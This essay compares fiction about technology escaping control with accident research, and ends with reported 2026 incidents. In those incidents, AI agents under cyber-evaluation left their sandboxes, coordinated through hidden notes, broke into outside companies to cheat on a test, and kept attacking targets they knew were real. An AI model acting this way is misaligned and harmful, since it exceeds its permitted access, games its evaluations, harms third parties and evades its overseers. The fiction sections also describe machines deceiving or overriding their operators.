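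Dyson preferred the approach biologists took in the 1970s, when they halted gene-splicing experiments for ten months, agreed on rules for containing them, banned the most dangerous ones and went back to work. He did not conclude that governments should forbid research, and had debated this at Davos in 2001 with Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who wanted scientists to give up some lines of inquiry altogether. The biologists' approach depends on people stopping before they know how bad a risk is, which Julia could not bring herself to do.

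### Lem's older swarm

Farmer and Belin recommend one novelist, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, for his treatment of the ethics of making artificial organisms. Lem wrote about an evolved swarm in *The Invincible* (1964), nearly forty years before *Prey*.

The *Invincible*, a heavily armed spaceship, lands on the planet Regis III to find out what happened to its sister ship, the *Condor*. The crew come to believe that an alien vessel left self-copying machines there long ago, and that the machines fought one another and evolved. Two kinds survived, one resembling stationary metal bushes and the other resembling tiny insects. The insects are harmless in small numbers, but when threatened they gather into huge clouds and produce an electromagnetic surge that erases the memories of people and machines, which is how the *Condor*'s crew died.

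Lem's swarm is easier to believe in than Crichton's. Its members are about the size of insects, as Dyson thought they would have to be, and they have had ages to evolve instead of ten days. They also never become clever. The clouds they form react to threats but don't plan, and they outlasted more intelligent machines because they were simple, numerous and easy to replace. In Prey, evolution produces face recognition, impersonation and conspiracy within days, as if it inevitably led to intelligence. Natural selection does not always favor intelligence, and most living things have no brain.

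The two novels also support different responses. The *Invincible*'s crew attack with heavier and heavier weapons before they accept that the swarm belongs to the planet's ecology and that they could destroy it only by wrecking the planet. Rohan, the navigator, decides to ask that people leave it alone, which is possible because the ship can fly home. Jack cannot leave his swarm alone because it is a helicopter ride from Reno, but he can still burn it out because it has had only days to spread.

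## The common structure of these stories

Lem's swarm predates Crichton's, and much of the rest of Crichton's plot is older still. In outline, someone begins an ambitious project and adds safeguards that make everyone feel secure. The people in charge ignore a warning. A small event then sets off a failure, which spreads until the operators can no longer use their controls. The creation escapes or destroys its makers, and the danger remains when the story ends.

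Few stories include all eight stages. In the tables below, italics mark the places where a story departs from the outline.

| Stage | *Westworld* (1973) | *Jurassic Park* (novel) | *Prey* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious project | A resort full of lifelike robots | A park of cloned dinosaurs | A flying camera made of particles |
| Safeguards | Guns with heat sensors, a central shutdown | Fences, a single sex, lysine dependence | A sealed plant with filtered vents |
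| Ignored warning | A supervisor reports a spreading fault | Malcolm predicts failure | *Staff see the danger and hide it* |
| Small trigger | *Nobody finds one* | A thief briefly turns off the fences | *A deliberate release* |
| Spreading failure | Faults reach all three worlds | The outage leads to a restart and a second outage | The swarm multiplies and infects staff |
| Operators shut out | Staff suffocate in the control room | For hours, staff cannot undo the sabotage | Nobody can direct the swarm |
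| Escape or destruction | Robots kill the guests | Dinosaurs kill staff, and Costa Rica bombs the island | The swarm kills staff before Jack destroys it |
| Surviving danger | *The robots run down* | Animals are loose on the mainland | Jack cannot be sure he got it all |

Other works make a useful comparison. In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), the student Victor Frankenstein builds a living creature from parts of dead bodies. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", is set in a factory that makes artificial workers out of living matter. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter.

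| Stage | *Frankenstein* | *R.U.R.* | *2001* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious project | Making a living being | Ending human labor | A voyage to Jupiter |
| Safeguards | *None* | Robots without feelings or wishes | A computer model with a perfect record |
| Ignored warning | *Nobody else knows of the work* | Some Robots have fits, and the managers scrap them | *The crew take the warning seriously* |
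| Small trigger | Victor runs away when the creature wakes | A scientist makes a few hundred Robots more sensitive | HAL reports a fault in a working part |
| Spreading failure | Each rejection makes the creature angrier | Robots rise up around the world | HAL turns on the crew |
| Operators shut out | The creature orders Victor to obey | Robots seize the managers' power station | HAL will not let Dave Bowman back into the ship |
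| Escape or destruction | It kills Victor's brother, friend and bride | Robots kill every human but one | HAL kills four of the five crew |
| Surviving danger | The creature promises to burn itself and disappears | *The Robots have won, and two fall in love* | *Bowman disconnects HAL* |

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States puts a computer in command of its nuclear missiles. In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), a defense computer called Skynet starts a war and sends a killer cyborg back in time. In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan, the founder of a search-engine company, invites Caleb, a young programmer, to his remote house to test a robot named Ava.

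| Stage | *Colossus* | *The Terminator* | *Ex Machina* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious project | A defense that cannot panic or hesitate | A network trusted to run all defenses | A machine with a human mind |
| Safeguards | A sealed mountain that nobody can enter | *Barely mentioned* | Locked rooms, key cards, a remote estate |
| Ignored warning | *Its designers are pleased when it exceeds their plans* | Police think the visitor from the future is mad | Earlier robots tried to break out |
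| Small trigger | It detects a Soviet counterpart | *None* | Caleb changes how the doors respond to a power cut |
| Spreading failure | The two machines join forces | Nuclear war | *Confined to one house* |
| Operators shut out | Nobody can reach the machine to switch it off | *Told only in the 1991 sequel* | Caleb is trapped behind doors he cannot open |
| Escape or destruction | It fires missiles until both governments obey | Machines hunt the survivors | Ava and another robot kill Nathan |
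| Surviving danger | Colossus rules the world | The war is still to come | Ava reaches a city |

The loss of the controls is one of the most consistent stages of these stories, and it often happens because a safeguard depends on something the makers have stopped thinking about. In *R.U.R.*, written seventy years before *Jurassic Park*, the managers hold off the Robots with an electrified fence, which works until the Robots capture the power station. In *Ex Machina*, Nathan has set his doors to lock during a power cut, so Caleb only has to change that rule for the next outage to free Ava.

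In *Colossus*, Charles Forbin seals the machine he designed inside a mountain to protect it from enemy agents. The safeguard works as intended, but it also protects the machine from Forbin. Victor Frankenstein takes his only precaution late. Fearing that the creature and the mate he promised it will have children, he destroys the mate before she is finished. InGen has the same worry about its animals, so it makes them all female.

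The most interesting departure is in *2001*, where Bowman and his crewmate Frank Poole act on the warning, as Crichton's managers should have done. When HAL seems to have made an error, they meet in private and agree to disconnect it if the error is confirmed. HAL reads their lips through a window, and that conversation leads to the killings. A warning is much less useful if the system can find out how its operators plan to respond.

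### Four causes of failure

The outline does not specify why control fails. In these stories, the system may malfunction, behave in ways nobody foresaw, rebel, or obey a badly stated goal, doing what people told it to do instead of what they wanted.

| Cause | Examples |
|---|---|
| Malfunction | *Westworld* (1973), on the likeliest reading |
| Unforeseen behavior | *Jurassic Park*, *Prey*, Lem's *The Invincible* |
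| Obedience to a badly stated goal | *2001*, *Colossus* |
| Rebellion | *Frankenstein*, *R.U.R.*, *The Terminator*, *Ex Machina*, HBO's *Westworld* |

Some of these placements are debatable. Kubrick's film never explains HAL's behavior, and many viewers remember a machine that went mad or wanted to survive. Arthur C. Clarke's novel, written alongside the film, explains that HAL's makers built it to report information accurately, then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole. HAL cannot do both, begins to make mistakes, and kills when the crew threaten to disconnect it. Colossus argues in its defense that its makers wanted it to prevent war and that it has done so. *Prey* also belongs partly in the third group, since Xymos let a search for better swarms run without specifying what "better" should exclude.

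Of the six works by other writers, four involve rebellion, two involve obedience, and none is mainly about unforeseen behavior. The six are famous works, not a random sample, but including *Blade Runner* and *The Matrix*, also among the best-known films about artificial beings, would only increase the number of rebellions.

Stories about unforeseen accidents predate Crichton. In *Them!* (1954), for instance, atomic tests produce giant ants, but the film's only explanation is radiation. Crichton's distinctive contribution to the genre is to show how the accident results from a series of choices that seemed sensible to the people making them. In *Jurassic Park*, the dinosaurs can breed because of the frog DNA, and the staff fail to notice because of a setting in the counting program.

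Rebellion works well on screen. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which came out of four workshops with more than 150 experts in 2017 and 2018, points out that film and television need bodies, and that human actors make robots easy to identify with. An actor can play a robot that wants to be free, but a miscount like the one Spielberg left out of *Jurassic Park* is much harder to film.

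In a lecture outline, Dihal, a Cambridge scholar of AI stories, gives a deeper reason why writers who begin with a humanlike servant keep arriving at rebellion. People want artificial servants that can be companions, soldiers or nurses, and these jobs require human qualities such as judgment. A machine independent enough to do these jobs is also independent enough to refuse. This explanation does not apply to the compys in *Jurassic Park*, because nobody expected them to understand orders.

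### Asimov's stories against the Frankenstein complex

The American writer Isaac Asimov was tired of stories about robots that destroyed their makers. He called the fear behind these stories the "Frankenstein complex", and in the 1940s he began writing about robots as engineered products with safety features. His Three Laws of Robotics require a robot to protect people from harm, to obey orders unless this would break the first law, and to preserve itself unless this would break either of the others.

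The laws rule out rebellion, but a robot that obeys them can still cause trouble. In "Runaround" (1942), two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. They give the order casually, so it has little force. There is a danger near the pool, and Speedy's makers strengthened its instinct for self-preservation because it was expensive. Speedy approaches until the danger outweighs the order, then retreats, and ends up circling the pool at the distance where the two balance, while the engineers run out of time. One of them walks out into the deadly sunlight, and Speedy comes to rescue him because the first law overrides the other two.

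In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), an irritated physicist tells a robot to get lost, and it obeys by hiding among 62 others that look the same. Asimov had shifted the subject of robot stories from rebellion to obedience. His engineers generally solve the problem by working out what they had told the machine to do.

*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) calls Asimov's laws of robotics a narrative device and notes that most of the stories in his collection *I, Robot* depend on behavior that nobody could predict from the laws alone. The stories therefore give little support for using the laws as an engineering standard, but they show clearly how short, reasonable instructions can go wrong.

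In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, people lose control to machines that mean humanity no harm. The machines manage the world economy under a broad version of the first law, and they make small, deliberate errors that reduce their opponents' influence. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, concludes that humanity no longer decides its own future, and she is content with this. Forbin is horrified when Colossus offers the world much the same bargain twenty years later.

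### Overreachers, doubters and Langdon Winner

In his work on horror, the philosopher Noël Carroll describes the "overreacher plot". A scientist or magician prepares an experiment and often makes a speech to justify it. The experiment succeeds, then turns against its maker or innocent people, and someone has to confront the result. The fault lies in wanting knowledge that people should not have. *Frankenstein* is the model, and Hime's reading of Crichton as a critic of hubris fits this plot well.

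Carroll's "complex discovery plot" better explains the ignored warning. A monster appears, a few people discover it, and they have to convince a skeptical authority before anyone will fight it. According to Carroll, this delay lets talk about the monster build dread before it arrives, and viewers enjoy knowing more than the generals and police chiefs who refuse to believe in it.

*Jurassic Park* combines the two plots. Hammond and Wu are overreachers, while Grant and Malcolm find the evidence and have to convince them. The doubters get their proof in the animal count scene. In *Westworld*, the supervisor fails to convince anyone in time. Horizons' *Cinema, fact and fiction* uses both films as examples of the overambitious scientist. It treats the Cassandra, whose true warnings nobody believes, as a separate type, usually a woman, though Crichton's Cassandras in these two stories are men.

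Carroll studied fiction, but the political scientist Langdon Winner found the same theme in political thought about technology. *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) examines the recurring idea that technology has slipped out of human control. Winner thinks this idea undermines three old beliefs: that people understand best what they have made, that they firmly control it, and that tools are neutral and do good or harm depending on how they are used. The supervisor in *Westworld* admits that nobody knows exactly how the robots work, so he has given up the first belief, though his employers still hold the second.

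In Winner's own account, people lose control of technology without a monster or a rebellion. Through "reverse adaptation", they change their goals to suit the tools they have, as Mars Hill Audio explains in introducing an extract from the book. For example, a town that builds wide roads for cars may end up arranging its shops, schools and working day around driving. Each machine works as intended, but residents would find it very hard to go back.

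Thrillers are poorly suited to showing this process because it has no moment of failure. E. M. Forster came close in "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live underground in the care of a vast machine and have begun to worship it by the time it breaks down. *R.U.R.* also shows some of it, since people stop having children once Robots do all the work. The directors of Delos keep a dangerous resort open to protect tourist confidence, though tourists' safety was the reason they needed that confidence.

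Winner also returns to *Frankenstein*, and argues that Victor's great failure is that he makes something new and then tries to forget it, without considering how it will live in the world. On this reading, Victor should have looked after his creation, whereas the usual moral of the overreacher plot is that he should never have made it.

### What researchers found when they counted

Critics choose their examples, and a few well-known stories can make any pattern look universal. Four research groups have examined larger collections.

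Osawa and colleagues took the broadest view of fictional AI. Seven specialists from Japan's association of science fiction writers helped them choose 115 AI systems, dating from 1912 to 2019, for their variety, influence and originality. Two raters separately scored each system on nine features, including friendliness, consciousness, language and resemblance to a human, and their scores agreed closely. A computer then sorted the systems into four clusters.

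| Cluster | Number | Typical example | Average friendliness (0 to 1) | Average year |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Human: a person in artificial form | 46 | Astro Boy | 0.84 | 1979 |
| Buddy: a conscious vehicle or tool | 26 | HAL 9000 | 0.56 | 1981 |
| Infrastructure: a networked system | 25 | Skynet | 0.82 | 1994 |
| Machine: a device with little understanding | 18 | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | 0.58 | 1978 |

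The average friendliness across all 115 systems is about 0.73, and even the cluster that includes Skynet scores 0.82. These figures are probably much higher than people who know AI fiction mainly from films would expect, because only seven of the systems first appeared in a film, while 93 first appeared in novels or stories. Friendliness is also a poor measure of safety, since Asimov's economic Machines would score well on it. The researchers did not record whether people lose control in each story, or why.

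Osawa and colleagues found that systems made up of many units acting as a crowd tended to seem less human, and they suggest that people struggle to imagine a mind made of many simpler ones. This may be why the swarm in Crichton's *Prey* ends up copying human faces and living inside human bodies.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal took a different approach, looking for the hopes and fears in about 300 works of fiction and nonfiction. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, set out the resulting scheme, in which each hope contains a matching fear:

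- Immortality: AI keeps people alive and healthy. The fear is inhumanity, in which they become more machine than human.
- Ease: AI frees people from work. The fear is obsolescence, in which nobody needs them.
- Gratification: AI satisfies every desire. The fear is alienation, in which people prefer machines to one another.
- Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others. The fear is uprising, in which that power turns on them.

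"Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality" groups stories about AI into pairs of hopes and fears, and argues that control determines which of the two people get. Crichton's stories fit this scheme, but they can start with the hope from one pair and end with the fear from another. In *Westworld*, Delos sells gratification and gets something like an uprising, which the paper pairs with dominance. Xymos, the company in *Prey*, starts closer to dominance, with a military contract. The scheme is less useful for sorting causes, because "uprising" covers both Skynet in *The Terminator*, which decides to kill people, and the swarm in *Prey*, which evolved to hunt.

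The other two studies concern scientists. *Of power maniacs and unethical geniuses* (Weingart, Muhl and Pansegrau, 2003) analyzed 222 films and found that filmmakers treated interference with the human body as the most alarming kind of research. They often showed scientists working in secret, away from universities and colleagues. The Independent reported that one screen scientist in five was mad and only 18 percent were women.

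*Chemists and their Craft in Fiction Film* (Weingart, 2006) describes how the team identified about 400 films, chose mainly those it could obtain, and coded them under about 120 headings. Students did most of the coding, and the team seldom checked whether two people coded a film the same way, so Weingart warns against treating the percentages as representative. About a fifth of the films showed secret research in private basements, and 51 percent showed science in conflict with ethical values.

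Only a quarter of the films about chemistry showed harmless discoveries. In more than half, the discovery was dangerous though nobody intended harm, and in the rest somebody did. Unintended harm is therefore common in films about science, even though most of the famous films about AI are about rebellion. This means the claim that Crichton was original applies only to how he explains such harm.

*Frankenstein 2.0* (Meyer, Cserer and Schmidt, 2013) examines 470 sequences from 48 films about artificial life, 35 of which involve something like synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms with new functions. Apart from a few classics, it includes only films that had taken in more than $10 million. It sorts the people or bodies behind the research into five types: independent scientists, rebellious employees, loyal employees, teams, and companies or regimes. Eighteen of the scientists were employees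 and eight worked independently.

Meyer and colleagues see a shift from the lone mad scientist to company research, where responsibility is harder to assign. In their example, *Jurassic Park*, Wu is a loyal employee, InGen drives the work, and the main researchers leave the island for the weekend before disaster strikes. Their evidence for the shift is suggestive but limited, because they mostly compare the films they studied with other scholars' descriptions of the old stereotype, and did not count how often each type appeared in each decade.

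All these collections have large gaps. Osawa and colleagues drew 107 of their 115 systems from Japan and the United States, and warn that their results may reflect a Japanese point of view. Cave and colleagues say their scheme describes English-language Western stories. Meyer and colleagues used a box-office rule, which favors Hollywood. Chinese, Indian, African and Latin American fiction is almost absent, so none of these studies can show that the pattern is universal.

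Japanese fiction gives some reason to doubt that this structure is universal. The Royal Society notes that Japanese stories more often present a robot as a friend or tool than as a servant. Astro Boy, from a comic that began in 1952, is a friend. Tetsujin 28, from another 1950s comic, is a giant robot with no will of its own. Whoever holds the remote control commands it, so people can lose control of it through theft but not through rebellion. *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection of research on how different cultures picture intelligent machines, also finds great variety, although Hollywood's versions dominate in the English-speaking world and beyond.

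### Does a thriller need a disaster?

Even a worldwide pattern might reveal more about storytelling than about technology. Dihal told the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that if Asimov's laws worked perfectly, "there would be no story". The Royal Society likewise observes that perfect worlds make dull fiction because nothing goes wrong. Times Higher Education's *Attack of the 20ft boffins* (2005) gives a commercial reason, which is that Rotwang, the mad inventor of *Metropolis*, sells more tickets than Marie Curie.

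Crichton defended himself in a 1999 speech to scientists by arguing that all professions look bad in the movies because their portrayal serves the plot. In films, he said, lawyers are unscrupulous, police officers are psychopaths and businessmen are crooks, so scientists have no special cause for complaint. He also said that people enjoy being frightened.

A little arithmetic shows how much follows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new technology will escape control, which is odds of 1 to 9. Evidence should change those odds according to how much likelier it is if the technology is dangerous than if it is safe:

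new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if dangerous ÷ chance of the evidence if safe)

If nine out of ten thrillers about the technology would end in disaster either way, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 9 however many films there are. The objection is therefore right that the number of stories in which machines escape is no evidence about how often machines will escape.

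Readers can check an argument inside a story against the world. Outside *Jurassic Park*, too, beans contain lysine, and a program that stops counting at the expected number will miss any extra animals. Such checks can also show that Crichton was wrong. Freeman Dyson calculated that the particles in *Prey* could never fly fast enough to chase anyone.

The demands of plot only partly explain why these stories share a structure. A thriller needs danger, but the danger does not have to come from technology. Discover's *20 Things You Didn't Know About... Movie Scientists* reports that scientific research caused 39 percent of the threats in more than 1,000 horror films shown in British cinemas between 1931 and 1984. The safeguards do not have to fail completely, either. Asimov's engineers usually repair the fault in the last few pages, and Bowman gets back into his ship and disconnects HAL.

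Plots have always needed conflict, so that need cannot explain why the stories change. Osawa and colleagues found no networked, infrastructure-type AI in their sample before 1970, when computer networks were just beginning. Meyer and colleagues describe company scientists, who appeared as biotechnology became an industry. Writers evidently take their dangers from the technology and institutions around them, so the stories are reasonable evidence of what was new or worrying at the time.

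Crichton denied that films reflect society, arguing that Hollywood's women had become sillier over fifty years in which real women gained independence. His example shows that films can misrepresent how people live, but they may still reflect what audiences want or fear. Crichton also attributed the mad scientist to Hollywood's need for a villain. Weingart thinks this explanation is too simple, because the character is older than cinema and descends from medieval and early modern tales of alchemists.

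## How far real accidents follow the fictional pattern

Real accidents are better evidence than thrillers of how often systems escape control, but researchers disagree about what to conclude from them. Their main dispute is whether careful people can run a dangerous, complicated system safely for decades. It began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant.

### Perrow's normal accidents

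Charles Perrow set out the pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He starts from the fact that designs, equipment, procedures and operators all fail at times, which is why engineers add alarms and backups. Occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way nobody anticipated, defeating the backups and confusing the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene, the trouble spreads. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow calls such accidents normal because they are inevitable in systems of this kind, even if they are very rare.

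Complexity and coupling are separate scales. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails, people understand what is happening even if they can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because somebody can replace an absent teacher or postpone a bad decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow concluded that if such a system could kill hundreds of people at once, its owners should abandon it, shrink it or redesign it.

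He did not think most accidents were of this kind. Far more often, a single component fails, and somebody could have prevented it. He counted the *Challenger* explosion, Chernobyl and the Bhopal gas leak in India among the avoidable disasters, because designers, managers and workers made large mistakes in all of them.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow's main example is the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. In that type of reactor, water in a sealed primary circuit carries heat away from the core and passes it to a secondary circuit, which drives the turbine. *Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's book for students at Ohio University, lists four failures within the first thirteen seconds:

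1. The pumps of the secondary circuit stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked and caused a false signal.
2. Emergency pumps started, but they were pushing against valves that had stayed closed since maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the warning lights.
3. Pressure rose in the primary circuit, and a relief valve opened as designed. It then stuck open and let cooling water escape.
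4. A light in the control room indicated that the relief valve had closed.

The plant had added the light because the valve had failed before. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, explains that the plant had chosen a cheap fix, a light that showed whether a signal had gone to the valve, not whether the valve had moved. For well over two hours the operators believed the valve was shut, while a third of the coolant drained away.

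Perrow thinks the operators would have handled any one of these failures easily. Together, the failures produced readings that made no sense. Pressure was falling in the core but rising in the pressurizer, a tank that cushions the circuit against shocks. The operators had been trained not to let that tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency water cooling the core. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), they did not realize that they were losing coolant. More than half of the core melted, and Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest.

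The valve light had much the same defect as the animal count in *Jurassic Park*. Both displays matched what the staff expected and could not show the condition they most needed to know about.

The warnings before the accident were less like those in Crichton's stories. An engineer at another utility had described the danger in a long memo, which reached both the regulator and Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor. In September 1977, operators at a plant in Ohio had made the same mistake with the same kind of valve and avoided damage partly because their reactor was running at only nine percent of capacity. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox wanted to alert its other customers, but their memo passed between offices for months. Eventually a man asked a manager about it at a water cooler. The manager said something like "it's okay, no problem", and the man could not tell which problem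 he meant.

Investigators called this a failure of communication. Perrow replies that the regulator received about 2,000 reports of safety events a year, and that people can tell which ones mattered only in hindsight. During the accident, so many alarms sounded that the operators had to turn some off. In Crichton's novels, by contrast, readers get one warning at a time, from a character they have reason to trust.

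A presidential commission put most of the blame on the operators, while consultants to the regulator blamed the equipment, the procedures and the training. Perrow supports the consultants' view by noting that the new instructions issued after the accident proved dangerous at another plant within months, and that experts then went back to something close to the old ones.

Perrow's claim that nobody could have prevented the accident is harder to accept. A light wired to the valve itself would probably have ended the trouble in minutes. He could answer that some other combination of faults would have surprised the operators later. That may be true, but it makes his theory difficult to test, since it predicts that an accident will happen but not which one or when.

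### Where the park belongs

Crichton's park is clearly complex on Perrow's first scale. Perrow lists limited understanding, indirect information and parts that serve several functions as signs of complexity, and InGen has all three. Its geneticist cannot predict what an animal will be like from its DNA, its staff watch the animals mainly through sensors, and one computer system runs the telephones, doors and fences. Perrow's chart puts work with DNA near nuclear plants, among the systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

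The park's power supply and computers are tightly coupled, so a change meant for one of them quickly affects the other. The breeding is not tightly coupled, because a population takes months to grow and leaves signs that anyone could have followed up. Perrow's theory therefore supports Ian Malcolm about the fences much more than about the animals. Perrow also says that in a typical system accident nobody did anything seriously wrong, whereas the park's collapse that weekend involved a saboteur.

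Perrow still gives Malcolm a better argument than chaos theory does for leaving some systems unbuilt. The argument rests on ordinary faults combining faster than the staff can understand them, rather than on tiny differences growing into large ones.

### Organizations that rarely fail

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes organizations that do hazardous work every day and hardly ever fail. It covers air traffic control, a California electricity company and, above all, flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Carriers might be expected to have many accidents, because jets land on a short, moving deck among fuel and bombs, many of the crew are about twenty years old, and almost everyone aboard is replaced within forty months.

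Before a jet lands on an aircraft carrier and hooks a cable, the crew must set four braking engines to suit its weight and speed. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft from a setting error. Experienced crew members guessed that crews across the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years.

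Rochlin and colleagues attribute this record to habits that look wasteful. Up to a dozen people listen while the crew call out the settings, ready to react to anything unusual. Sailors know enough of one another's jobs to take over in an emergency. The crew train constantly, and when the Navy cut one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks rise. Even the lowest-ranking person on the deck can halt flight operations without permission, and must do so if they see a danger. Superiors do not punish a mistaken halt. In *Westworld*, by contrast, the supervisor with the alarming figures has to persuade the others at a meeting.

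The weakness of this research is that it selected organizations for their success. Others may have had the same habits and failed. Perrow makes the same complaint about accident investigators, who blame the conditions they find after an accident but never visit plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

### Sagan on nuclear weapons, and Leveson on both schools

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) reproduces his list of their disagreements. High reliability theorists expect backups to make a reliable system out of unreliable parts, while Perrow's side expects them to add complexity and encourage risk-taking. High reliability theorists also think organizations learn from accidents, but Perrow's side thinks blame and faulty reporting hinder this learning.

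Sagan found that the weapons complex fitted Perrow's theory better. He explains in *Limits of safety*, a conference abstract, that backups share hidden weaknesses, failures spread quickly, and members of the organizations protect their own interests instead of learning. Borrie adds two examples. In 1961 a bomber dropped two nuclear bombs over North Carolina, and a single switch kept one of them from exploding after its other safety devices had failed. In 1979 American warning staff mistook a training tape for a real Soviet attack.

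Eighty years without an accidental nuclear war is a short record for so rare an event, although a high reliability theorist could cite it, and the fact that the switch worked, as evidence of safety. If the chance of such a war were 1 percent a year, the world would still have about a 45 percent chance of getting through eighty years without one (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45). Sagan therefore put the burden of proof on those who say the weapons are safe, and told them not to rely on "a perfect safety record that never really existed".

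The engineer Nancy Leveson rejects both schools. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson accept Perrow's account of complex systems but find his conclusion too gloomy, because he considers only backups as a remedy. They agree that backups can cause accidents. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of metal installed for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant. But designers can also replace a dangerous material, separate parts that do not need to be connected, or shape plugs so that the wrong ones don't fit together. Such changes often make a system simpler. Designers can also protect people without foreseeing every cause of failure, for example by providing lifeboats, which are useful whatever sinks the ship.

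Dulac and colleagues object to the other school on the grounds that air traffic control and aircraft carriers are not complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Controllers keep planes far apart to leave time to correct mistakes, and a carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather. The people who run these systems also know almost everything technical about them. The space shuttle, by contrast, flew with more than 3,000 waivers for problems that engineers had not fully resolved.

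Leveson and her co-authors also distinguish reliability from safety. A system of reliable parts can still be dangerous, as the frog DNA in *Jurassic Park* illustrates.

### The AI incidents of 2026

Companies test new AI models before release to learn what the models can do. Some tests measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The model runs in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from everything else, and lacks some of the safeguards in the versions customers use. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models in such tests had reached the internet and broken into other organizations' systems.

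Most public information about the first case comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which covers the fuller technical report. Hugging Face, the victim, is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The "agents" in the timeline are running copies of a model that can take actions on their own.

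| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in an internal software service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 4–8 | The agents' activity crashes the service; OpenAI rebuilds it, and the agents regain internet access |
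| July 10–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an automated attack |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests, and staff connect them to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face had caught the intrusion itself and, according to OpenAI's first statement (OpenAI, 2026), was already containing the damage when the two companies' security teams made contact. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of at least one, and copied login details, some internal data and four private collections of code. They also entered a few accounts at other companies and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

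According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to cheat on the test. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that some of its training had rewarded models for getting results in unintended ways.

According to the first statement, the models had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face, and early press coverage reported that this had raised their scores. According to the August account, the break-in did not raise their scores. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they had read that the test also checked how they found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

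Anthropic began reviewing its own records on July 23 because of OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems, belonging to three organizations. The earliest of the six dated from April. Anthropic stopped all such tests on the first day of the review, notified the organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. It had reached two of the organizations by then, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

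In the most serious case, the model Opus 4.7 took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application.

Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests. The instructions stated that there was no internet connection, but there was one, and the models treated the real computers they found as part of the exercise. The models responded differently to evidence that the computers were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. The research model concluded that its target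 was real and stopped. In August, Meta disclosed a similar accident in another test by Irregular, and TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration too.

### The incidents against the fictional sequence

The incidents follow the first half of the usual fictional outline better than the second. Italics again mark departures from it.

| Stage | OpenAI | Anthropic |
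|---|---|---|
| Ambitious project | Measuring how well models can attack software | The same |
| Safeguards | A sandbox with one link to an internal service | A sandbox that was supposed to be offline |
| Ignored warning | Staff see early signs and let work continue | *None reported* |
| Small trigger | An agent leaves a note for others | A misunderstanding about the connection |
| Spreading failure | Agents share what they find and reach other companies | *Separate incidents* |
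| Operators shut out | *Staff stop the tests* | *Staff stop the tests* |
| Escape or destruction | Agents copy data and login details | Models copy data and login details |
| Surviving danger | *OpenAI shuts the research model away* | *No sign that the activity continued* |

Both companies' containment was weaker than they believed, and both were slow to find out. At OpenAI, almost eight weeks passed between the first sightings and the alert that ended the tests. Anthropic discovered its earliest incident about three months after it happened.

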